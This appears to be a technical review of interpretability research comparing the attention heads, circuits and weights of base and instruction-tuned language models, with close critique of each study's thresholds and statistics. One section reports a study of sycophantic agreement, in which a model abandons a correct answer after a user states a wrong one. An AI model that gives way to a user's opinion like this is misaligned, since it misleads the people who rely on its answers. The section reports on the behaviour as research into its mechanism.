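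The same heads can serve many tasks even though there is no universal signal for compliance. In the function-vector experiments, the same 20 heads produce a different vector for each task, and the lexical head in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes "cities" for one request and "companies" for another. Tuning could strengthen these shared heads even if their output still depends on the task. The study of compliance signals can't test this, because it includes only instruct models and measures whole layers rather than individual heads.

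## Comparing whole circuits in base and instruct models

A list of important heads doesn't show how those heads work together, so researchers trace the circuit for one task in both a base model and its tuned version, then compare the two. Two early comparisons seem to disagree. Researchers concluded from one that fine-tuning strengthens an existing circuit, and from the other that it keeps most components but changes the connections between them. Both comparisons mainly concern models tuned on arithmetic, but later work on instruct models uses their terms.

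### Stronger heads for tracking objects

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compares LLaMA 7B with three tuned versions. Vicuna was trained on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat were both trained on the same synthetic arithmetic problems. Goat was trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, while FLoat was trained by updating all the weights.

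Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The right answer is "apple". Picking one of the seven objects at random would give an accuracy of 0.14.

Prakash and colleagues first used path patching to find the heads that directly affect LLaMA's answer, then worked backwards to the heads that those depend on. They discarded heads that made little difference and kept 72, counting a head separately for each token position where it acts. Information passes through them in four steps:

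1. Five heads at the first mention of the box seem to collect information about the surrounding phrase.
2. Twenty heads at the second mention detect where the object stands in the list.
3. Seven heads carry this position to the end of the prompt.
4. Forty heads use the position to attend to the object and copy it into the answer.

To test whether the tuned models use the same heads, the researchers ran each model with only these 72 heads active, replacing every other head's output with its average.

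| Model | Tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat | Arithmetic (all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size gave accuracies close to zero. The 72 heads also had the same functions in all four models. For instance, when the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt whose answer was elsewhere in the list, the same groups of heads shifted the answer to the object at that position.

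They then copied head outputs from Goat into LLaMA on the same prompt. With the outputs of Goat's object-copying heads, LLaMA reached Goat's accuracy, which isn't very surprising because those outputs contain the answer. LLaMA also improved substantially with the outputs of Goat's position-carrying heads. This result is more informative because LLaMA's own later heads then had to find the object, so Goat evidently encodes the position in a form that the base model can use.

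The evidence is weaker for instruction tuning. Vicuna was hardly more accurate than LLaMA, so there was no real improvement to explain through the circuit.

The comparison is also harder to interpret when the search for a circuit starts from scratch in Goat. Prakash and colleagues found 175 heads there, including 54 of LLaMA's 72 in the same group. The head overlap is 54/(72 + 175 − 54), or 0.28. But even if Goat's list had contained all 72, the overlap would have been only 72/175, or 0.41, because the lists differ so much in length. That difference was partly the researchers' choice, because path patching ranks heads without providing a cutoff, and they started with 90 heads in LLaMA and 200 in Goat before discarding any.

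One appendix result is good evidence for reweighting. When LLaMA ran with only Goat's 175 heads, its accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77, about two-thirds of the way to Goat's accuracy. No weights changed, so the gain came from switching off the other heads, some of which presumably worked against the right answer. With FLoat's 175 heads, LLaMA's accuracy rose only to 0.69.

### New connections for arithmetic

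In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such results may not carry over to tasks that a base model does badly. They trained Pythia 1.4B on five kinds of arithmetic. With LoRA, accuracy rose from 18% to 81% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, from 16% to 93% on continuing number sequences, and from 19% to 93% on least common multiples. They repeated the addition and subtraction experiment with GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT 6.7B.

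At ten checkpoints during training, as well as before it, they scored every connection by comparing a prompt with a corrupted version, such as one with a minus sign in place of a plus:

score(e) = |(e_corrupted − e_clean) · g|

Here e_clean and e_corrupted are the signals that pass along the connection in the two runs, and g is the gradient of the loss, averaged over five points between them. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the corrupted signal replaced the clean one. The top 5% of connections form the circuit. The researchers then calculated a change rate, separately for components and for connections:

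change rate = (1/n) Σₜ (changes between checkpoints t and t + 1) / (number in the initial circuit)

Connections changed at two to three times the rate of components, mostly in the middle layers. The pattern was the same with LoRA and with training that updated all the weights, and it appeared in all three models.

Part of this difference comes from the counting method. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does. If tuning replaces nine of a head's ten connections, that counts as nine losses and nine gains among connections, but possibly no change among components. The rate also adds up changes between successive checkpoints, so a connection that drops out and returns counts twice even if the final circuit is the same as the initial one. Wang and colleagues checked how stable their circuits are when the prompts change, but they did not use this variation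 as a baseline for the change from tuning.

They also gave extra trainable parameters to the five layers whose connections had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random. This suggests that the changes mark places where learning matters. But choosing whole layers can't separate the effect of the connections from the effect of the heads they join.

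Both studies may well be right about their own tasks. LLaMA already answered two-thirds of the box questions correctly before tuning, so tuning had a working circuit to strengthen. Pythia initially got four out of five additions and subtractions up to 300 wrong, so its circuit largely produced wrong answers. If the results differ because Pythia had more left to learn, instruction tuning should mostly reweight heads on tasks that base models can already do on request, and be more likely to rewire circuits for requests that they usually fail.

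### Knowledge conflicts in three pairs of models

Pandere and colleagues compared whole circuits in the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B, using a task on which tuning clearly changes behaviour. Each prompt states a falsehood and then begins the same sentence again, as in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The model can follow the prompt and continue with "basketball", or rely on what it learned in pretraining and continue with "soccer". Removing facts with answers longer than one token left 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. Most are about athletes and their sports (70% for Llama and Qwen, 61% for Gemma).

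Reliance on context is the share of prompts on which the model follows the false statement. In Llama it fell from 0.675 in the base model to 0.263 in the instruct model. But when the same falsehood came in a longer passage with supporting details, followed by a question, base and instruct models answered according to it 88% to 100% of the time, so the instruct models had not simply learned to ignore the prompt.

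To decide between gating and rewiring, Pandere and colleagues set up this rule:

| Head overlap | Connection overlap | Change in reliance on context | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Small | No change in behaviour |
| High | High | Large | Gating, same connections |
| High | Low | Large | Gating, changed connections |
| Low | Low | Large | Rewiring |

They fixed the thresholds in advance, with "high" meaning above 0.6 and "low" meaning below 0.3. Values in between are ambiguous.

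Two lists of ten heads must share at least eight heads (an overlap of 0.67) to exceed the upper threshold, since sharing seven gives an overlap of only 0.54. For an overlap below 0.3, they can share at most four, so tuning would have to replace at least six of the ten.

Pandere and colleagues ranked the heads in two ways. The first uses gradients to estimate how much a small change in a head's output would shift the balance between the two answers. By this measure, the base and instruct models share eight of their top ten heads in Llama and nine each in Qwen and Gemma. The second measures how strongly a head pushes toward each answer, which gives separate lists of context heads and memory heads. The table below shows the overlap between base and instruct models, averaged over these two lists.

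| Model | Reliance on context, base | Reliance on context, instruct | Head overlap | Connection overlap (top 50) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.74 | 0.61 | Gating, same connections |
| Qwen | 0.645 | 0.220 | 0.60 | 0.39 | Gating, connections ambiguous |
| Gemma | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.82 | 0.54 | Gating, connections ambiguous |

The heads also largely kept their roles. Pandere and colleagues gave each head an index from −1 (pushes only toward the remembered answer) to +1 (pushes only toward the answer in the prompt):

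S = (c − m) / (|c| + |m|)

c and m are its pushes toward the two answers. Only two or three heads per model family changed sign. The important heads stayed in the upper half of the network, and their median layer moved by two at most.

To test whether the heads affect reliance on context, the researchers amplified the top five context heads or the top five memory heads, replaced their outputs with averages, or set them to zero. All six interventions changed reliance on context in the predicted direction in all six models. These 36 results are not independent, because averaging and zeroing the same heads should have similar effects. A control with random heads provides better support. Replacing the outputs of five random heads from the upper layers with averages changed reliance on context by at most 0.03 on average, while doing the same to the context heads lowered it by 0.31 to 0.83 in the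 base models and 0.10 to 0.34 in the instruct models. Intervening on the memory heads had weaker effects, which did not clearly exceed those of random heads in either version of Llama.

The instruct models relied less on context to begin with, so their smaller drops need not mean that context heads matter less there. As a proportion of the starting value, the drops are similar: 46% in base Llama and 38% in its instruct version, 64% and 55% in Qwen, and 95% and 92% in Gemma. The context heads therefore account for about the same share of context-following before and after tuning, which fits reweighting well.

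### How far the gating verdict depends on the rule

This rule uses connections only to sort the gating cases, so a gating case would still count as gating even if the two circuits shared no connections. Of their top 50 connections, the base and instruct models share 28 in Qwen, 35 in Gemma and 38 in Llama. A researcher who gave connections equal weight would probably call the Qwen result partial rewiring.

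The overlap of connections also depends on how many of them one compares, as an appendix to the paper shows.

| Connections compared | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Top 50 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Top 100 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

All three models would count as having kept their connections with a cutoff of ten, and all three would be ambiguous with a cutoff of 1,000, so the difference between Llama and the other two comes partly from the choice of 50. No model falls below 0.3 at any cutoff in the table, so none would count as having changed its connections.

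It is hard to know how much overlap to expect if tuning changed nothing important. Pandere and colleagues show that their overlaps are far above those of random lists, but this is a weak baseline because two versions of one model are unlikely to have unrelated circuits. In the arithmetic study by Wang and colleagues, the circuit for addition and subtraction shares 51 of its top 100 connections with the circuit for multiplication and division, an overlap of 0.34. Qwen's base and instruct circuits for the same task overlap by 0.35 at that cutoff. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but 0.35 seems low for two versions of one circuit. As with the instruction heads, comparing the circuits found from two halves of one model's prompts would give a better baseline.

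Qwen's head overlap is also borderline. Its 0.60 (0.603 before rounding) is the average of 0.67 for context heads and 0.54 for memory heads. With one fewer shared context head, the average would have been 0.54 and Qwen's result would have been ambiguous. The gradient-based ranking gives Qwen a comfortable 0.82 for the top ten heads but 0.54 for the top 20. LLaMA and Goat's overlap of 0.28 would count as low under these thresholds, although Prakash and colleagues concluded that tuning had enhanced an existing mechanism.

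A more basic gap is that the paper infers reweighting from the stability of the heads but does not show that new head strengths cause the new behaviour. The index S can't show this, because it stays the same if a head's two pushes both double. On average it hardly moved (−0.009 in Llama, +0.003 in Qwen and −0.046 in Gemma), and in Qwen it moved slightly toward context even though the model came to rely on context much less. The new behaviour could also come from feed-forward networks that retrieve the remembered fact more strongly. One could test the reweighting explanation by rescaling the base model's context and memory heads to their strengths in the instruct model and checking whether reliance on context falls from 0.675 to about 0.263. Pandere and colleagues mention copying activations between the two models as future work.

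The result also has limited bearing on how heads read instructions. The prompts contain only a false sentence and the start of its repetition, with no request or chat template, so the experiment concerns how heads weigh two sources of information. The version with a longer passage is closer to a request because it ends with a question, but tuning barely changed Llama's or Gemma's behaviour there, and the researchers did not compare connections for it.

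### Heads that carry a user's opinion

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of individual heads more directly. They studied why a model gives up a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with four-choice science questions that it answers correctly until the user adds something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

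For each head, they took its output at the last token from the run without the opinion and copied it into the run with the opinion. The head's effect is the share of the original preference that this restores:

effect = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

Δ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the answer that the user named. Suppose Δ is 4 without the opinion and −2 with it, a difference of 6. If copying one head's output raises Δ from −2 to −1.4, the head has an effect of 0.6/6, or 0.1.

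As a control, the researchers swapped the letters of two answer choices, which changes the correct letter without adding an opinion. Two groups of heads emerged:

- Opinion heads are in layers 0 to 16 and matter only when the user states an opinion. Their outputs reveal which answer the user named, but not which answer is correct.
- Answer retrieval heads are in layers 17 to 31 and matter in both cases. They carry whichever answer the model is about to give.

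Opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the answer rather than the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues moved an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as a retrieval head's output did. Retrieval heads then use the pointer to look up the answer. There are also few opinion heads. Replacing the outputs of just four of them with their outputs from the run without the opinion reduced the rate of agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5%.

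The researchers then looked for the same heads in the base model.

| | Opinion heads | Answer retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads in common | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects across heads | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope (instruct effect against base effect) | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the instruct model's top ten, in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| The same heads in the instruct model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

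Tuning barely changed the retrieval heads and amplified the heads that carry the opinion. This is close to what reweighting predicts and resembles the finding that base models already have most of the lexical task heads found in their instruct versions. It also fits Davidson and colleagues' result that the later layers of some base models can use a task signal from the instruct model.

The amount of amplification is less certain. Some heads are in the instruct model's top ten partly by chance, so the rise from 0.051 to 0.116 probably overstates the amplification somewhat. The slope of 1.33 probably understates it. A slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, so the effects of early heads must vary about twice as much in the instruct model as in the base model (1.33/0.68 ≈ 1.96). For late heads, the ratio is about 1.05. The correlation of 0.68 also means that either tuning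 strengthened some early heads much more than others or the measurements are noisy.

The two models also received different prompts. The base model has no chat template, and phrases like "I believe" depend on a distinction between user and assistant that it may not have learned. Chen and colleagues therefore gave it plain text with the opinion as a bare statement, "The answer is (B)", followed by "The answer is (". The instruct model received the same wording inside its chat template, so part of the amplification could come from the template. The effect is also measured as a share of the total shift in the model's answer. The base model may copy the repeated phrase through other heads, which would make the opinion heads' share smaller even if their outputs were equally strong.

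A user's opinion is not an instruction, but it bears on the response, so this comparison comes closer to instruction following than one based on a false sentence about a footballer. It also shows that counting shared heads can miss a change in the size of their effects. The two models share seven of ten opinion heads, an overlap of 0.54, which would be ambiguous under Pandere and colleagues' thresholds, although the individual effects suggest amplification.

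### How far matching heads prove a matching mechanism

Two models can behave identically and still have different circuits. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six GPT-2 models with the same architecture, five of which differ only in their random training seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate at completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To find out how many heads carry the answer, the researchers replaced the outputs of small sets of heads with those from a prompt with the opposite answer. Changing the answer in more than 90% of cases took three heads in OpenAI's GPT-2 and two in each of the other five models.

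The converse inference, from matching heads to a matching mechanism, is the one that matters for base and instruct models. He and colleagues don't compare such pairs, but they provide a general account of what experiments can establish about a model's internal workings. For any claim, they consider the mechanism closest to the real one for which the claim would be false. D is the average amount of evidence that one intervention provides against that closest alternative. To establish the claim with an error probability of at most α, an experiment needs on average at least

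log(1/α) / D

interventions. If D is zero, no number of interventions is enough.

Claims close to a threshold therefore need many interventions to test. Testing the claim that a set of heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time, with α = 0.05, takes at least about 180 interventions if the true rate is 95%, but at least about 5,200 if it is 91%. Reading the result directly off a sample is unreliable in such cases. When the researchers tested many candidate sets on the same 100 prompts, they would have accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the rate was still 16%. Qwen's average overlap of 0.603 is similarly close to its threshold of 0.6, and the 764 prompts behind it may not be enough to show whether the true average is above the threshold.

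A threshold, like a cutoff in a ranking of heads, can make a gradual change look like a new circuit. He and colleagues followed one of the GPT-2 models through the second half of its training, with the threshold at 95%. The best pair of heads had success rates of 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3%, so by this measure the circuit grew from two heads to three and then shrank back to two. Accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% throughout.

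Tuning can change what a head copies without changing how important the head is, as in the invented translation example. Comparing only lists of important heads cannot detect this change, even with more data, so D is zero for the claim that tuning has preserved the mechanism.

A set of heads can be enough for a task without the model needing them. He and colleagues could usually show with a few hundred or a few thousand interventions that some small set of heads was enough, but ruling out every single head and every pair took more than 100,000. The 72 heads from LLaMA are nearly enough for object tracking in Vicuna, but Vicuna might have other heads that could do the same. Tuning on arithmetic apparently added or strengthened other routes to the answer, outside the circuits that Prakash and colleagues found. When they removed all the object-copying heads in their circuit for LLaMA, accuracy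 fell to 0.19, close to guessing. Removing the larger groups of these heads that they had found in Goat and FLoat, the models tuned on arithmetic, lowered accuracy only to 0.41 and 0.51.

However, researchers can often establish precise claims about heads. He and colleagues tested 223 claims on seven instruct models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and established 220 of them. Each claim was that some set of at most k heads is enough for a simple task with a plain-text prompt. The three failures all concerned a threshold of 98%, where the true success rates were around 98.0% to 98.1%. The same method could test whether one fixed set of heads is enough in both a base model and its instruct version. It would take separate tests to find out whether those heads write the same information and depend on the same earlier components in both models.

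## Moving weights and activations to find what tuning wrote

Comparing circuits shows which heads and connections a behaviour depends on before and after tuning, but not which weights tuning had to change. A head can behave quite differently after tuning even if its own weights hardly changed. To test whether a head's own weights explain the change, researchers can copy either its weights or its output from the instruct model into the base model and measure how much of the instructed behaviour appears.

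### Where a change sits and where it shows

The components in these experiments are attention heads and neurons. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward network. It responds to a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of its response. Wu and colleagues instead used "neuron" for a column of a head's weight matrices.

Suppose a neuron in layer 3 responds to requests for capital letters, and a head in layer 12 carries its signal to the end of the prompt. Tuning triples the neuron's response but doesn't change the head's weights. On the same prompt, the head now passes on a much stronger signal and may also attend more to the instruction. The table shows what three transplants into the base model would do in this case and in the opposite case, where tuning changed only the head.

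| Transplant into the base model | Tuning changed only the neuron | Tuning changed only the head |
|---|---|---|
| The head's output | Behaviour returns | Behaviour returns |
| The head's weights | No effect | Behaviour returns |
| The neuron's weights | Behaviour returns | No effect |

Copying the head's output gives the same result in both cases, so only the weight transplants can locate the change. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025), which studies facts that models learn during fine-tuning, similarly points out that a copied activation overwrites whatever was there and carries the effects of all earlier components. Its method swaps weights separately at each token position. For instructions, this could show whether the tuned weights matter while the model processes the verb or only once it starts to respond.

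Transplanting attention weights has the same limitation. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) ran identical prompts through two checkpoints of one model and replaced the attention weights of all heads in a band of middle layers with those from the other checkpoint. This carried over about 72% of the difference in how a biasing cue in the prompt sways the answer in Tülu, and 61% in OLMo. Swapping ten sets of layers outside the parts of the network that the paper had linked to the effect carried over between −29% and 14%. However, two random sets in Tülu that included layer 17 carried over 63% to 74%, so the middle layers were not the only ones that mattered. This is good evidence that changes in where heads attend can account for much of a change in behaviour. But the swap would have worked just as well if those heads' own weights had been the same in both checkpoints.

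### Measuring how much of the instructed state returns

Sun and colleagues applied both kinds of transplant to instruction following, using the public base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B.

The six tasks come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They are to avoid commas, add a title, divide the response into sections, put it in quotation marks, highlight a number of sections, and write in English capitals.

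It is hard to tell from a long response how far one transplanted component has moved the model, so Sun and colleagues measure an internal state instead. For each task, they run the instruct model on prompts with and without the instruction and average the difference in its residual stream at a fixed position:

v = average of [z(prompt with instruction) − z(prompt without instruction)]

They do this at every layer and keep the layer whose vector best restores the behaviour when added to the base model. This is usually layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model, 20 of 32 in the 8B model and 27 of 40 in the 13B model. F in the recovery formula is then the similarity between v and a model's residual stream at that layer. Copying a component's tuned weights closes some share of the gap in F between the two models, and that share is the component's weight recovery. Its output recovery is the share closed by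 copying its tuned output instead. The prompt stays the same throughout, unlike in ordinary activation patching. A component with high output recovery and low weight recovery carries the instructed state, but tuning wrote that state elsewhere.

### Neurons in shallow layers and heads in the middle

On the capital-letters task, the two scores are high for mostly different components. Output recovery is highest for heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight recovery is highest for neurons in shallow layers.

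Sun and colleagues then disabled the top components of each ranking and, separately, restored them in the base model. Disabling a few of the middle-layer heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them recovered little of the behaviour. Disabling the shallow neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. The researchers conclude that these neurons are candidate sources of the change, and that the heads gather their signals and pass them on. Beyond the layer where they measure F, heads again restore little, while neurons are both necessary and sufficient for a large part of the behaviour, apparently because they turn the instructed state into words.

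This study also measured attention directly and found that the instruct model's ten most critical heads attended substantially more to the instruction than the same heads did in the base model, and more than random heads in the instruct model. The comparison somewhat favours the instruct model, because the researchers chose the heads for their importance in that model. But together with the weak recovery from heads, the result suggests that attention to the instruction can rise mainly because the heads receive a different input.

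To connect the two groups, Sun and colleagues took the 20 heads with the highest output recovery and traced each back to the 200 neurons whose weight changes best supplied what the head needed. They then compared these neurons with those they found through weight recovery. The table gives the average overlap across the six tasks.

| Model | Best-matching head | Average of top 5 heads | Average of top 20 heads |
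|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.542 | 0.493 | 0.353 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.572 | 0.495 | 0.342 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.543 | 0.505 | 0.365 |

The 3B model has about 229,000 neurons, so random lists of 200 would share almost none. But the method itself produces some of the overlap, because both rankings multiply the same weight changes by gradients of the same measure F, and an early neuron can affect F only through the residual stream that the heads also read. A better baseline would be the overlap for heads that don't matter for the task.

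### How far the split between neurons and heads holds

The comparison puts heads at a disadvantage because Sun and colleagues transplant all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output matrices. Each head in Llama 2 13B has its own key and value matrices, so these could be transplanted too, but the paper's definition leaves them out in general.

The groups also differ in size because the researchers restored equal percentages of heads and neurons, from 1% to 5%. In the 3B model, 5% of the neurons contain about 106 million weights, while the query and output matrices of 5% of the heads contain about 26 million. Restoring neurons would therefore have some advantage even if tuning had spread its changes evenly over all weights. Size probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results, since restoring the middle-layer heads had little effect even though they are important to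 the tuned model, but a comparison with equal numbers of weights would be fairer.

The ranking of neurons is mostly an estimate, too. Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for the 13B model. Sun and colleagues therefore used a gradient approximation that takes seconds:

estimated recovery = average of [Σₚ Δθₚ × ∂F/∂θₚ] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

Δθₚ is the change that tuning made to weight p, and the gradient measures how sensitive F is to that weight in the base model. The estimate agrees with the exact method on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model, but only 53% in the 8B model and 49% in the 13B model. It agrees on 66% to 68% of the top 20 heads in all three. The claim about shallow neurons is therefore best supported in the smallest model.

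Independent evidence gives some support to the importance of neurons. On average, tuning changed the weights of feed-forward networks more than those of attention, although the size of a change doesn't show whether it matters. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares how strongly feed-forward networks and attention write toward refusing a request. Feed-forward networks wrote more in 11 of 12 combinations of model and measurement method, and the difference between base and instruct models was concentrated in late layers. The study measures what components write, not where tuning stored the change, so it fits Sun and colleagues' late neurons better than their shallow ones.

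Restoring the 5% of heads and neurons that ranked highest by weight recovery brought back a substantial part of instruction-following performance in the base models, more than restoring those chosen by output recovery. Sun and colleagues also used their scores to merge specialist models, giving each specialist more influence over the components where it scored highest. A coding model and an instruction model merged this way scored 54.0 on IFEval, compared with 40.3 for a plain average of their weights and 35.5 for the instruction model alone. The merged model cannot have outscored the instruction model just by preserving its components, so the gain is weak evidence about which components handle instruction following.

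The main limit is the choice of tasks. Sun and colleagues used these six because the other IFEval tasks did not produce vectors strong enough for the analysis. All six concern the form of a response, and none requires a different operation on the material, such as translating or classifying it. The measure also detects only one direction at one layer, so a component that helps the model follow the instruction in another way would score zero.

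Within these limits, the results favour reweighting for the heads, which seem to do the same job as before with a stronger or clearer input. The results are less clear for the neurons. The tuned weights that determine when a neuron responds restored more than those that determine what it writes, but the neuron could be responding more strongly to the same patterns, which would be reweighting, or responding to new ones. The important neurons also differ between tasks, since restoring the top 2,000 for one task usually helped that task most. The tasks therefore share a division of labour between layers rather than a single set of components.

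### The vector at the end of an instruction

*Weight Patching* measures whether an instructed state has formed, but gives less evidence about what later layers do with it. *Patches of Nonlinearity* studies that later processing and makes the strongest claim so far that tuning adds something new. It uses OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters at three stages: the base model, after supervised instruction tuning, and after preference tuning.

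The eight tasks include two pairs, each with the same questions but different instructions. Given an adjective, the model has to state either its antonym or its comparative form. Given an animal, it has to state either its typical colour or whether it can fly. The other four tasks concern metaphors, implied answers, counting objects and sarcasm.

An instruction vector is the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, which in these prompts is always a full stop or a colon. To test what it contains, the researchers run the model on an instruction and a question, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." followed by "hot", and save the vector at the full stop. In a second run, the input is only a filler token and "hot", and they replace the filler's vector at one or more layers with the saved one. The saved vector can't contain the answer because the full stop comes before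 "hot" and the model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones.

The score is the rise in the answer's reciprocal rank. If "cold" moves from tenth place among possible next tokens to second, its reciprocal rank rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. For the 1B models, the table shows the largest average gain from patching one or two layers.

| Task | Base | Supervised | Preference-tuned |
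|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Comparative | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Animal's colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Can the animal fly? | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The base model's vectors work at least as well as those of the tuned models. In the 7B models, the best gains for these four tasks average 0.07 at all three stages. Simple classifiers can also identify the instructed task from the vectors with over 98% accuracy in both base and tuned models, even when the instruction is rephrased. This is good evidence that pretraining already produces instruction vectors. However, the best layers for patching differ. For antonyms, the best combinations in the 1B base model mostly include layer 1, while those in the tuned models mostly include layer 3.

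The gains are small, though, and close to zero for counting objects. A vector from one or two layers evidently leaves out much of what a model normally takes from an instruction. The answer's raw score can also change differently from its rank. For antonyms, the best patch of one or two layers lowers that score by 5.4 in the 1B base model but raises it by 1.7 in the supervised model. The researchers rely mainly on rank because patching can shift the raw scores of all tokens at once.

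Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, also found that models finish processing an instruction before they carry it out. They patched Llama models using pairs of minimally different prompts. Replacing selected residual-stream vectors changed the answer up to a certain layer but had little effect after it. This layer was at a similar depth for single tasks and two-step tasks.

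### Superadditivity

According to *Patches of Nonlinearity*, instruction vectors are superadditive, which means that patching two layers together does at least as much as the sum of patching each alone:

f(xᵢ ∪ xⱼ) ≥ f(xᵢ) + f(xⱼ)

xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at layers i and j, and f is the effect of patching them. If layer 4 alone gives a gain of 0.02 and layer 8 alone gives 0.03, superadditivity requires a gain of at least 0.05 from both. This matters for every method that scores components one at a time, including weight recovery, because a component may seem useless only because its partner is missing.

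On the question of whether an animal can fly, patching layers 4 and 8 of the 1B base model together gives an average gain of 0.17, while no single layer gives more than 0.05. Patching layers 5, 8 and 10 together gives 0.22. For antonyms in the supervised 1B model, however, layer 3 alone gives 0.14, and adding layer 14 leaves the gain at 0.14.

The paper's statistical test cannot support its claim that the inequality holds significantly for all models and tasks. For each of 100 samples, the researchers recorded 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it did not. The average lies between 0 and 1, so a t-test should compare it with 0.5. But the reported t-values, which range from −985 to about −5,000, match a comparison with 50. For example, an average of 0.99 gives exactly −4,901, a value that appears several times in the results. A comparison with 50 would be significant whatever the data. The t-value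 for layers 3 and 7 in the supervised model, one of the paper's main examples, implies that the inequality held in only 39 of the 100 samples.

Superadditivity therefore seems to occur for some combinations of layers but isn't a general property of instruction vectors. Sun and colleagues found a related effect among shallow neurons, where disabling a fairly small set made performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

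### Tracing routes without intervening

Because of superadditivity, the researchers wanted to avoid patching components one by one. Their method relies on the fact that, for any particular input, a network's nonlinear parts act like fixed linear ones. With a simple activation function, for instance, each neuron is either on or off. Given which neurons are on and where each head attends, the whole computation is a sum over routes from input tokens to the output.

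A route might run from the full stop through a head in layer 2 and a head in layer 7 to the end of the prompt. Multiplying the matrices along the route gives its contribution to the score of every possible next token. The researchers keep a route if it places the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. There are too many routes to check, so they follow each head only to the token it attends to most, then repeat the analysis with the top two and top three. They apply this method only to the 1B models.

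For most tasks, more of these routes start at the last token of the instruction than at other positions. The instruction about flying is an exception. It says "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly." and then asks the model to print "yes" or "no". Most routes start at the first full stop, where the task has already been fully stated. This suggests that the model summarizes a task as soon as it can.

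A head counts as active if it takes part in routes from the last instruction token. If the vector selects a later pathway, two instructions should activate similar heads in early layers and different heads in later ones. The table shows how much the active heads overlap between the antonym and comparative tasks.

| Layers | Tokens followed per head | Base | Supervised | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
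| 0–2 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0–2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 6–9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 6–9 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 10–15 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 10–15 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The researchers conclude that early layers build instruction vectors with nearly the same heads for every task, and that these vectors then act as "circuit selectors" for later layers. A base model can build the vectors, but the researchers call instruction tuning "indispensable" for making them work as selectors.

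### Whether only tuned models select a pathway

The results support a narrower claim, that the heads the two tasks use in layers 6 to 9 overlap less after tuning. This holds when following one, two or three tokens. With three, the overlap is 1.00 in the base model and 0.68 in the preference-tuned one. In layers 10 to 15 there is no consistent difference, and with two tokens the base model separates the tasks most. Tuning may therefore move the separation earlier in the network without creating it.

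Even the result for the middle layers rests on one pair of tasks in one small model. The analysis with two tokens used about 20 samples and the one with three about 15, because each took more than a day to run. The overlaps have no error margins. The method also misses some of a head's activity because it follows only the tokens the head attends to most. If it follows one token, it finds no route from the instruction through a head that gives 0.5 of its attention to the first token and 0.3 to the instruction.

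Other results count against the idea that base models can't use their instruction vectors. Patching the base model's vector into a prompt without an instruction improves the answer's rank as much as patching does in the tuned models. This isn't conclusive, because a general signal such as "answer with an adjective" would help with both antonyms and comparatives. But Davidson and colleagues found that the later layers of some base models, including OLMo 2 7B, can use function vectors from instruct models.

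The tracing method also shows only which heads lie on promising routes, not whether the vector caused the model to use them. One could test selection by replacing the antonym vector with the comparative vector while the base and supervised models process "hot". If the later heads and the answer switched only in the supervised model, that would be strong evidence for the claim.

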